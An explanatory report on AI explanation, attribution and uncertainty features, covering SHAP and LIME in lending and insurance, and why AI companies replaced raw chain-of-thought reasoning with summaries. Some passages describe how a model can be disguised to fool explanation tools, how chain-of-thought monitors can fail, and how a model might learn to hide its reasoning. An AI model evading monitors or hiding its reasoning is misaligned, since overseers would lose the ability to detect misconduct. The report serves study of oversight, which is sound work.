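# What happens to AI explanation, attribution and uncertainty tools when they become product features

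## What are these tools, and how does a product feature differ from an oversight tool?

AI explanation, attribution and uncertainty tools are methods for showing why an AI system gave an answer, where the answer came from and how uncertain the answer is. Researchers developed many of them to study models whose workings nobody can read directly, such as neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Companies now build the same methods into products for customers, who often have no technical training.

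Explanation tools are meant to show why a system produced a result. The form most people have seen is a panel in many chat assistants that opens to show the steps the system worked through before it replied. Feature attribution, an older form of explanation despite its name, gives each of a model's inputs, such as income or late payments, a share of the credit for one prediction.

Attribution tools trace an answer to its origins. Source attribution links a statement to a document that should support it, as the numbered links in an AI search engine's answer do. A link has citation fidelity if the linked document contains the claim. Training-data attribution, which few consumers have seen, estimates which training examples shaped a given output.

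Uncertainty tools indicate how much to rely on a result. Software that reads invoices, for example, often puts a percentage beside each figure it extracts so that a clerk knows which ones to check by hand. The usual standard for these percentages is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, or P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p. About 80 in 100 of the figures marked 80% should therefore be correct. Calibration doesn't guarantee that the percentages are useful, because a system that gets 70% of its figures right and marks every one 70% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the clerk choose which to check.

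### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's occupation, but the refusal letter gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason. The applicant finds this easy to believe, and her income may even be modest, but a higher income would not have changed the decision. If she earns more for a year and reapplies, the model will reject her again. The case follows an example from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quoted in the law firm Cooley's note on the bureau's guidance to lenders, *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023).

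The letter in this example is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a credit-scoring system really marks people down for the age of their car, then "age of automobile" is the faithful reason, even if the person who gets the letter finds it absurd.

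Explanation software can go wrong in the way the letter did because much of it never examines the model's own reasoning. Instead, it fits a second, simpler model to the first one's behaviour and takes the reasons from that. The fit can't be perfect everywhere, since a perfect copy would just be the original model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, compare this to a court clerk whom a prisoner asks why the judge refused him parole. Without asking the judge, the clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason.

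The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks a refused applicant does not need the real reason, or at least not always. As Babic and Cohen describe her view, the decision must be justifiable under the rules of the community. A bank that cannot interpret its model may therefore offer any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score or a short work history. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the one that moved the decision-maker, and that a merely permissible reason does not help them plan. A bank could also meet Hadfield's standard with a true statement about credit scores while its model was responding to race. The standard might work for deciding whether a particular refusal can stand, but it does not help anyone find faults in the model, because the bank can often find an acceptable reason whatever the model did.

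Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so any method will misrepresent the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", and that it is more useful to establish whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

### The same tool in two settings

Reasoning models, now common in chat assistants, generate text called a chain of thought before they answer. A developer or another model can read this text for signs that the reasoning model is cheating at its task. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect properties of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability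 Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor chains of thought an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

Reading of this kind is internal oversight, which means a developer using a tool to find faults or misconduct in its own models, before and after release. The same text can also be shown to customers, often as a reasoning summary, a shorter version that another model writes for display. It is then a product feature and serves a different purpose. An expert doing oversight is looking for problems, so the strangest output is the most valuable. Strange output makes it harder for a customer to decide whether to trust an answer, whether to buy the product, or whether it will satisfy a regulator.

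Interviews from before the chatbot era show the difference. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the models. The engineers checked whether the inputs with the most weight made sense. When they didn't, the engineers had often found a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data with no causal basis. These implausible weightings also made organisations reluctant to show explanations to end users, as did slow computation and the risk of exposing private data. Some organisations had human experts vet each explanation first.

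Many of these organisations defined success as a small gap between an expert's intuition and the explanation. A company can close that gap in two ways, and the results look alike to the customer. It can fix the model, which benefits everyone, or it can adjust the explanation until the expert stops objecting, which removes the warnings that made the tool worth having.

A feature can help customers do better work without accurately explaining the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to show what drove a model's decision. When the model is right, the tool highlights random meaningful words. When the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed what drove the model's decision. A product team could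 reasonably ship such a tool, but an engineer would learn nothing from it about why the model fails.

In practice, the two uses overlap, because some customers are engineers who buy the tools for debugging. Expertise is also weak protection against misuse. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers at news organisations, cites earlier work in which data scientists often over-trusted and misused explanation tools.

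### Why companies ship these features

Law is the best-documented reason. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons. According to CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant may not see why a factor matters. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the same rule to lenders that use AI. The bureau has since archived the circular, but the rule is in the commentary itself.

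European law has moved the same way. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, according to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that Dun & Bradstreet must also explain any difference between the result she received and the one the profiling actually produced. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, as set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

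These rules require true reasons, which many explanation methods can't guarantee, but they contain little about how to check them. The US commentary lets lenders choose among methods of selecting reasons, and Article 86 contains no test of whether an explanation is correct.

Bhatt and colleagues heard other motives in their interviews. Financial firms needed explanations for internal audits of their models, one company needed them to answer customer complaints, and data scientists hoped they would help to "narrow down where things are broken." One research scientist recalled that senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, which some organisations came to treat as a formality. Sales and competition are harder to document as motives, because companies seldom publish their reasons for building a feature, but it is easy to see how they could matter. A buyer who has to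 defend a purchase to a risk committee would prefer a product that explains its outputs, and once one vendor offers citations or confidence scores, a rival that doesn't would look careless.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell whether such a feature has become more accurate or only more convincing.

1. Is there a public measure of whether the output is true? User ratings do not count, and neither does expert approval. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The measure has to be one the tool can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this independence, meaning that the check must be able to refute the explanation. One such check deletes the words that an explanation marks as decisive and looks at whether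 the model's decision changes. Another scrambles the model's internal numbers; if the explanation stays the same, it was never about the model. These checks rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem.

2. Has that measure improved as the product developed? One good score may only mean that the test was easy. What counts is the same measure on successive versions, and developers can collect some of this cheaply: *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt with which any capable language model can grade a chain of thought for legibility (can a reader follow it?) and coverage (does it include the reasoning that the answer needs?). Better models do not guarantee better scores. As models learn to solve harder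 problems without writing out their reasoning, there may be less in the text to read.

3. Who sees the full signal? A lender may hold every score behind a refusal while the applicant gets a few phrases, and an AI company may keep the chain of thought and show customers a summary. The loss matters because even full access can fail. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways: the chain of thought lacks the relevant information, or contains it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or states it clearly and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. A summary can add omissions of its own, and its reader has no original to compare it with.

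4. Is the signal itself being optimised, directly or through users' preferences? A developer optimises it directly by rewarding a model in training for reasoning that looks good. The indirect route runs through preference data, records of which of two answers people or models preferred, which companies use to train and rank AI systems. If people prefer answers with tidy reasoning and many citations, training will produce more of both, whether or not they are accurate. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned early that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy subjective demands might end up, deliberately or not, with misleading but plausible ones. For chains of thought the worry is widespread enough that researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta put their names to a joint paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability*,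 whose subtitle calls the opportunity "fragile". Optimisation need not do harm, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training aimed expressly at monitorability improved it across several settings, including in models where it had already declined. Whether the gains survive further training, or a model's attempts at evasion, is unknown.

### Two hypotheses about the market

The hopeful hypothesis is that paying customers find errors and penalize suppliers for them. Some customers can do this easily. A company that processes 100,000 invoices a month will soon know whether results marked "95% confident" are right 95% of the time. A bank that sends out false reasons for refusals risks trouble with its regulator, so it has reason to question its supplier. An engineer will drop a debugging tool that keeps pointing to the wrong bug. Products also meet far more cases than a research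 benchmark contains, and sales can pay for measurement that a university group could not afford. If this hypothesis is right, public measures should appear and improve, and buyers should move towards the tools that score best.

The pessimistic hypothesis is that customers cannot see the errors, so they reward explanations that look right, whether or not they are. A false reason for a refusal reads just like a true one. Refused applicants might discover the error by comparing their letters, but Babic and Cohen note that people subject to an algorithm's decisions often have no chance to "share and compare", and the European consumer group BEUC complains in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers have no insight into why a decision went against them. Often the person reading the explanation is not the buyer either. A bank pays for the software and the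 applicant reads the result, so a letter that provokes no complaint may be all the bank requires. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, and a company with something to sell has that incentive in full. If this hypothesis is right, sales and satisfaction should rise while measured accuracy stalls or nobody publishes a measure of it.

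Both could be true of different tools, depending largely on how hard it is for a customer to check each one. Anyone can test a citation by opening the link, although few people may do so. Confidence scores take longer to check because a firm has to wait to learn how thousands of cases turned out, which a single user will never know. Testing an explanation usually requires experiments on the model, which often only the company that sells it can run.

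## What became of feature-attribution explanations in lending, insurance and cloud software?

Lenders gave customers reasons for automated decisions long before the term "explainable AI" was in use. A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant, such as years in a job or number of late payments, and adds them up. A lender that refuses an applicant can see where she lost the most points and list those items in the refusal letter, often as reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "length of employment". These reasons closely match how the model reached its score, because the model only adds up the points.

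With the old scorecards, lenders could read off a fixed number of points for each input. A machine-learning model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no fixed points, because it may count a short job history heavily against one applicant and not at all against another. Feature attribution gave lenders a list that looked like the old scorecard, with a number beside each input.

### How the methods work

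The best-known method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The method treats the inputs as the players and the model's score as the winnings. Suppose a model's score is 0.50 with no information about an applicant, 0.62 with only input A, 0.58 with only input B, and 0.80 with both. Together the two inputs add 0.30, but how much each adds depends on which comes first.

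| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| B, then A | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value is the average: 0.17 for A and 0.13 for B. The shares add up to exactly 0.30. For a model with d inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

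The number of possible combinations of inputs doubles with each extra input. As AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* points out, a full calculation is impractical for a model with 50 inputs, which has about a quadrillion combinations. SHAP, the software that made the method popular, estimates the answer from a sample of them instead. It also needs a way to leave out an input, since most models require a value for every one. A common solution is to substitute values from other people's records. If the model uses both age and driving experience, this can create a 19-year-old with thirty years of driving experience. The model still scores this impossible person, and the score is included in the average.

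LIME, the other popular method, makes many altered copies of one case, collects the model's score for each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal of both methods as finding the simple model g that minimises

Σ [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

where f is the model under study, x′ is an altered copy, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP chooses them so that the result has the properties of Shapley values.

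A partial dependence plot describes the model as a whole. To draw one for age, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20, leaves the rest of their records unchanged and averages the model's predictions. She then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on, and joins the averages into a curve. A flat curve is supposed to mean that age makes no difference.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must still give the true principal reasons for denying credit, whatever model they use. The official commentary on the rule suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. It accepts two ways of choosing them from a scorecard. The lender can pick the items on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

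The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given in a denial letter. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for job history and 25 for late payments. People who just passed average 30 and 40, so compared with them, her biggest shortfall is late payments (15 points versus 10). All applicants average 45 and 42, so compared with them, it is job history (25 points versus 17). Both letters would be true, but she would probably act on them differently.

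SHAP also depends on a choice the analyst makes, though a less visible one. Its values measure the difference from a baseline, such as an average customer, and the analyst picks that baseline. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions "might change significantly" when the baseline changes, and that they could also change dramatically when a user makes the approximation more precise. Two honest lenders using the same model could therefore send the same applicant different reasons.

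Even an exact Shapley value doesn't show what would happen if an applicant changed something. In the example above, A's share is 0.17, but removing A while keeping everything else lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.58, a drop of 0.22. The two numbers differ because the share is an average over several situations, including ones she isn't in. This supports Babic and Cohen's complaint that after-the-fact explanations are a poor guide to action, partly because they are not unique. They would rather have lenders and others use models simple enough to read directly where possible, and admit openly that such models are sometimes less accurate.

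On paper, European law comes closer to giving the applicant what she wants, because the Court of Justice has suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act would also cover her, since the Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring. The list also includes pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. Article 86 has had little practical effect so far because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027.

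### Explanation as a cloud service

The large cloud companies turned these methods into features that customers could switch on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced SageMaker Clarify to find bias and to help explain "model behavior to stakeholders and customers" (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Detects Bias*). Clarify combined SHAP with partial dependence plots. By October 2022, it could explain live predictions in near real time (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions*), which removed one of the obstacles that had kept explanations from end users a few years earlier.

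Google offered Vertex Explainable AI, with three methods related to Shapley values. Microsoft made its Responsible AI dashboard generally available in November 2022, bundling explanations with tools for studying errors and fairness. Microsoft says the dashboard explains a customer's model indirectly, by training a simpler stand-in model and applying SHAP to that.

Vendors sold explanation features for several purposes. AWS's *Model Explainability* uses a rejected loan as its first example of a question the tool can answer, and lists regulation, trust and debugging among the tool's uses. AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* mentions explanations for loan officers and customers. A bank could reasonably conclude that one tool would serve its engineers, its compliance department and rejected applicants.

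Google Cloud warns users that attributions cannot by themselves show whether a model is fair, unbiased or of good quality, and that a strong attribution shows only what the model uses, not what causes outcomes in the world. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* adds that attributions can be deliberately manipulated through adversarial attacks. These limits are serious for a compliance department but tolerable for an engineer looking for clues.

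### What practitioners made of the tools

Bhatt and colleagues, whose interviews showed that engineers were the main audience for explanations, also found that feature importance was the most common technique and Shapley values its most common form. Loan officers at one organisation and insurance risk analysts at another received such explanations. Both organisations evaluated them by "completeness", which means that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, as 0.17 and 0.13 add up to 0.30 above.

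Completeness is a weak test for this purpose because the Shapley formula guarantees it. A calculation with a bug might fail, but an explanation based on people who could not exist will pass. The sample was also small, with only about thirty of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed in the group that discussed explanations in use. Around half of that group's organisations were academic or non-profit.

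*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including several banks. Many had tried LIME and SHAP to understand particular predictions but were generally uneasy about the tools, mostly because of their instability and limited transparency. A data scientist in finance found LIME "highly volatile, depending on the seed", the number that starts the software's random sampling. The same person got consistent results from SHAP, though consistent results can still be wrong, and would not call that consistency good enough.

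Running several explanation methods is an obvious precaution if one is doubtful, but the methods can disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the same denial.

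To measure how much explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues applied six of them to models trained on four datasets. They checked whether pairs of explanations picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. The COMPAS dataset holds records of criminal defendants and a commercial tool's estimates of their risk of reoffending. It has only seven features, yet for a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in partly opposite orders in multiple cases. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which has twenty features, and worse again on news text, where most pairs agreed on both word and rank for fewer than a tenth of the top words.

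On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they worked with large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two methods that worked with single pixels were almost uncorrelated.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley share measure slightly different things. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 knew that the raw numbers weren't comparable. They still wanted the methods to agree on which features mattered most, and a lender needs that agreement when writing a letter.

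In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations for one model and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of their answers about how they resolved such conflicts in their own work, they described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A lender faced with conflicting explanations can, without lying, pick the one that is easiest to defend.

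*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which came partly from work at the AI monitoring company Arthur, proposes instead to train the model itself so that different methods give more similar explanations. The paper sensibly treats explanations as one signal among several. But two methods with the same blind spot can agree on an incorrect explanation, and training for agreement removes disagreement as a warning that something may be wrong.

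### Models that pass inspection

So far the errors have been accidental, but a company could also hide a model's behaviour deliberately. SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots all test a model on made-up cases, so a model that can detect those cases can produce acceptable results for them and bad results for real people. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars worked in much the same way, detecting emissions tests and cutting exhaust fumes only while they lasted.

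Slack and colleagues tried this with three datasets. They built models whose decisions depended only on race, or only on gender for the German credit data, and wrapped each in a second model that switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. They then checked which feature the explanation tools ranked first.

- Against LIME, the disguise worked almost completely. The harmless feature took first place for every test case in COMPAS and in a dataset on crime in American communities, and for 91% of cases in the credit data. The disguised models made the same decisions as the original biased ones every time.
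- Against SHAP, one harmless feature displaced the sensitive one in 84% of COMPAS cases, 85% of credit cases and all of the communities cases. With two harmless features the rates fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for communities. The disguise also had a price, since the model departed from the original biased decision in 9% to 25% of cases.

A cheating lender would therefore have found SHAP harder to fool than LIME, but could still have fooled it. In the credit data, disguising the model from SHAP changed one decision in five, which might cost the lender more than it gained by discriminating. Researchers have since worked on defences against these attacks, and *SHLIME* (2025) claims in its subtitle to foil them.

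The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, has guidance on reviewing predictive models. According to Xin, Hooker and Huang's *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), the association expects insurers that base their rates on tree-based models to supply a plot for each input and a rational explanation of the relationship it shows.

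Xin and colleagues trained a model on French car insurance data to predict how many claims each driver would make, using 14 facts about the driver, the car and the policy. They then altered it so that its partial dependence plot for age became nearly flat. Age and driving experience are closely related, so drawing the plot requires predictions for many combinations of the two that hardly any real driver has. The altered model's predictions changed mainly for those combinations. They stayed almost the same for real policyholders, so an insurer that used them to set prices would have charged most people the same as before.

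Insurers may have little reason to hide the effect of age, which is often a lawful basis for car insurance prices, but the method also flattened a plot for race in a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. In a simulation, several weak relationships between inputs were enough for the method to work, without one very strong one. However, making a plot flatter generally means changing the predictions for more real people.

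Huang and Hooker call the result "interpretability arbitrage", in which the explanation satisfies the regulator or the board but the decisions don't change. They showed that an insurer could do this, but not that any insurer has. An insurer could also mislead its regulator by accident. If youth raises a model's predicted risk for men and lowers it by the same amount for women, the average effect of youth is zero, and a careless reader will conclude that youth doesn't affect anyone's predicted risk.

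As a remedy, Huang and Hooker suggest dividing real customers by age, location or whatever else matters, and comparing the model's decisions for each group. A regulator with access to the predictions could do this without any explanation software. It would defeat the disguises described above, because they leave the decisions about real people mostly unchanged. However, it would not produce a reason for an individual's refusal letter, so a lender with a complicated model would still need some form of attribution, or a simpler model.

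### The case for debugging

Engineers can reasonably reply that they never needed the tools to be perfect. Suppose a loan model gives great weight to the application's reference number. That number shouldn't affect risk, so an engineer checks the data and finds that one branch, which handles risky loans, numbers its forms differently. She deletes the column, retrains the model and tests whether it does better on new applications. She used the attribution only to decide what to check, and her experiment provided the evidence. If the attribution had been wrong, she would have wasted an afternoon, whereas a misled applicant might lose a year.

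The attacks also matter less here, because nobody is trying to deceive the engineer. Google Cloud lists debugging first among the advantages of feature attribution, followed by finding inputs that a model can do without. One consultant told Hong and colleagues that the most important features are usually banal, and that the interesting ones begin around fifth or sixth place. A refusal letter that gives four reasons would leave those out.

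This reply is stated more firmly than the evidence supports. The evidence comes mostly from interviews between 2019 and 2022, in which people described their work, rather than from counts of faults found with and without the tools. Data scientists also have trouble using these tools for debugging, according to research that Krishna and colleagues cite, but engineers can test the explanations they are given.

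Debugging did not keep the paid services going. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will switch it off a year later. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can continue to use it, but AWS's *Clarify availability change* rules out new features. Microsoft has kept its dashboard but cut back the tools around it. In March 2025 a customer asked why his explanation charts had vanished, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the company had removed the older explanations tab and that he should use the dashboard (Smith, 2025, *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*).

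Neither Google nor AWS cites inaccuracy as a reason for the closures, and both now direct customers to SHAP itself, which is free and which AWS describes as "the same engine" that Clarify uses. The difficulty of charging for a wrapper around free software seems a likelier reason for the closures than complaints from buyers who had discovered that the attributions were wrong. Banks can still use these methods, but they will increasingly have to run and check them themselves. AWS still sells a service for evaluating language models, but it tells customers that the service does not replace tools for explaining predictions from the kind of tabular data that lenders and insurers use.

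## Why did AI companies show their models' reasoning and then hide it?

Lenders had to add separate software to explain their models, whereas reasoning models produce text that already looks like an explanation. OpenAI has never shown customers this text in full for the models it hosts. Anthropic and Google showed it in full for a time, then replaced it with summaries in 2025. By late 2026, the newest models from all three companies returned a summary only if developers asked for one. The companies gave several reasons for hiding the text, and the best supported is that rivals could use it to train competing models.

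### Hidden, then shown

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, and showed customers only a summary of the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three considerations behind this decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought in future.

OpenAI explained only the last of these at any length. It hoped to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI would not train it to make its chain of thought follow company policies or please customers. Without that training, the chain of thought might contain things OpenAI did not want customers to read, so the company decided to hide it. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages and said it was teaching the model to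 repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

Some developers objected from the first day. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for reasoning on suitable requests. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison (2024) complained that he would be paying for text he couldn't see. He called hiding the reasoning "a big step backwards" for anyone who needed to know how a model had handled a complex prompt. Willison took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company didn't want others to train their models on its work.

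In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run, and that showed its full reasoning. On 24 February Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also displayed its raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), showing the reasoning would make answers easier to understand and check. The company's researchers had also used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception, and some of them found the reasoning fascinating to read.

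Anthropic acknowledged several drawbacks to showing Claude's reasoning. The reasoning included wrong and half-formed ideas, and it sounded more detached than Claude's usual writing because Anthropic had not given it the training that shapes Claude's character. Nobody could be certain that it reflected what was happening in the model. Attackers might study it to find ways around Claude's safety rules. More speculatively, a model that learned its reasoning was displayed might start to hide some of it. Anthropic did not mention copying by rivals. It called the display a "research preview" and promised to reconsider it for later models.

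OpenAI had hidden untrained reasoning from customers, but Anthropic showed that a company could leave the reasoning largely untrained and still display it. Anthropic encrypted the rare passages that might be harmful, such as those about dangerous weapons, and showed a short notice in their place.

### The switch to summaries

In early 2025, developers could also read the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. Google had already removed it from the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access the model. In May, Google replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio with summaries, and developers protested on its forum in a thread titled *Massive Regression*.

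VentureBeat, which reported the protest, said visible reasoning had been one of Gemini's main advantages over OpenAI's models. One developer wrote that without the raw text, "I can't accurately diagnose any issues." Another described guessing at why the model had failed and trying repeatedly to fix it without making progress. A third had relied on the text to tune agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

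Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied to complaints that summaries had made the model's answers worse. He said the summary was "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model still reasoned in full and Google produced the summary afterwards. He also wrote, without giving a figure, that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app or ever would, so summaries made it a better product. He largely agreed with the developers about their own needs, writing that the value of raw thoughts was "clear" and that restoring them in AI Studio was "something we can explore".

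In a second reply in *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API conceded that Google needed to give developers more warning of such changes and asked them to help get the level of detail in the summaries right. Kilpatrick could imagine raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models took on more complex work, but Google's API still returns only summaries.

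Anthropic made a similar change with Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, three months after presenting visible reasoning as a way to build trust. A smaller model now summarized long chains of thought. Anthropic said that only about 5% needed this and that the rest were short enough to display in full. Customers who wanted all the raw text could ask the sales team for access. The documentation Willison quoted that day gave a different reason for the summaries, "preventing misuse".

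OpenAI had less control over gpt-oss, a family of models it released in August 2025 for others to download and run. These models expose their raw reasoning, partly for safety research and partly because they need that reasoning to use software tools properly. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the raw reasoning to their users, because it might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends having a second model summarise the reasoning and block anything harmful, as it does in ChatGPT.

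### What a summary costs a developer

After another model summarizes the chain of thought, the customer's software receives an encrypted copy of the original and, if the developer wants it, the summary. When the conversation continues, the software sends the encrypted copy back, and the company's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes this process and adds that the reasoning model never receives the summary. Google and OpenAI also carry a model's reasoning from one request to the next in encrypted form.

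A mistake in the summary therefore can't affect the answer to that request, so nothing in the answer will reveal it. The style of a summary can also be misleading. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks for the capital of France. The summary describes, in the first person, a plan to keep the answer brief while perhaps hinting at the charm of Paris. The answer then names the city in one sentence. A reader could easily take the summary for the model's own notes.

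Summaries frustrate developers most when something goes wrong. Suppose an online shop's agent refuses a refund that it should have allowed. The raw reasoning might show that the agent read the purchase date 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and so decided that the customer had missed a 30-day deadline. A summary might show only that the agent compared the purchase date with the refund policy. The developer would then have to test the date, the policy and her own instructions in turn to find the cause. Google advises developers to study the summaries when a model gives an unexpected response, but this helps only if the summary includes the step that went wrong.

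Developers also pay for reasoning they can't read, because all three companies charge for the full chain of thought, whatever the length of the summary. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so a developer can see that a request was expensive but not whether the model was making progress or repeating itself. OpenAI warns that a request may reach its token limit during the reasoning, in which case the developer pays but gets no answer.

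Some customers have lost detail from the summaries too. In July 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started a forum thread called *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* after they disappeared. A partial fix brought back only headings. In a later test, the same model received a puzzle about finding one fake coin among twelve through both Codex and the paid API. Codex returned five headings, such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy", while the API returned paragraphs about what the model was trying to work out. The test used only one puzzle, but both requests specified detailed summaries.

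A month earlier, McCanna, a user of Anthropic's coding agent, had searched the logs on his computer for the agent's reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, he reports finding a 600-character encrypted signature and no text.

### Copying by rivals

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but rivals can also distil them without permission. Chains of thought are especially useful for this because the new model can learn the steps to an answer as well as the answer itself. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that distilled models have matched and sometimes beaten the originals at a fraction of the cost. Distilled models also often lose the original's safety training, so a company can have public-safety as well as commercial reasons to prevent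 copying.

In February 2026, all three companies disclosed attempts to copy their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

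| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Some of this activity directly targeted chains of thought. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, and a company that wants to copy a model's coding ability can learn a lot from the code itself.

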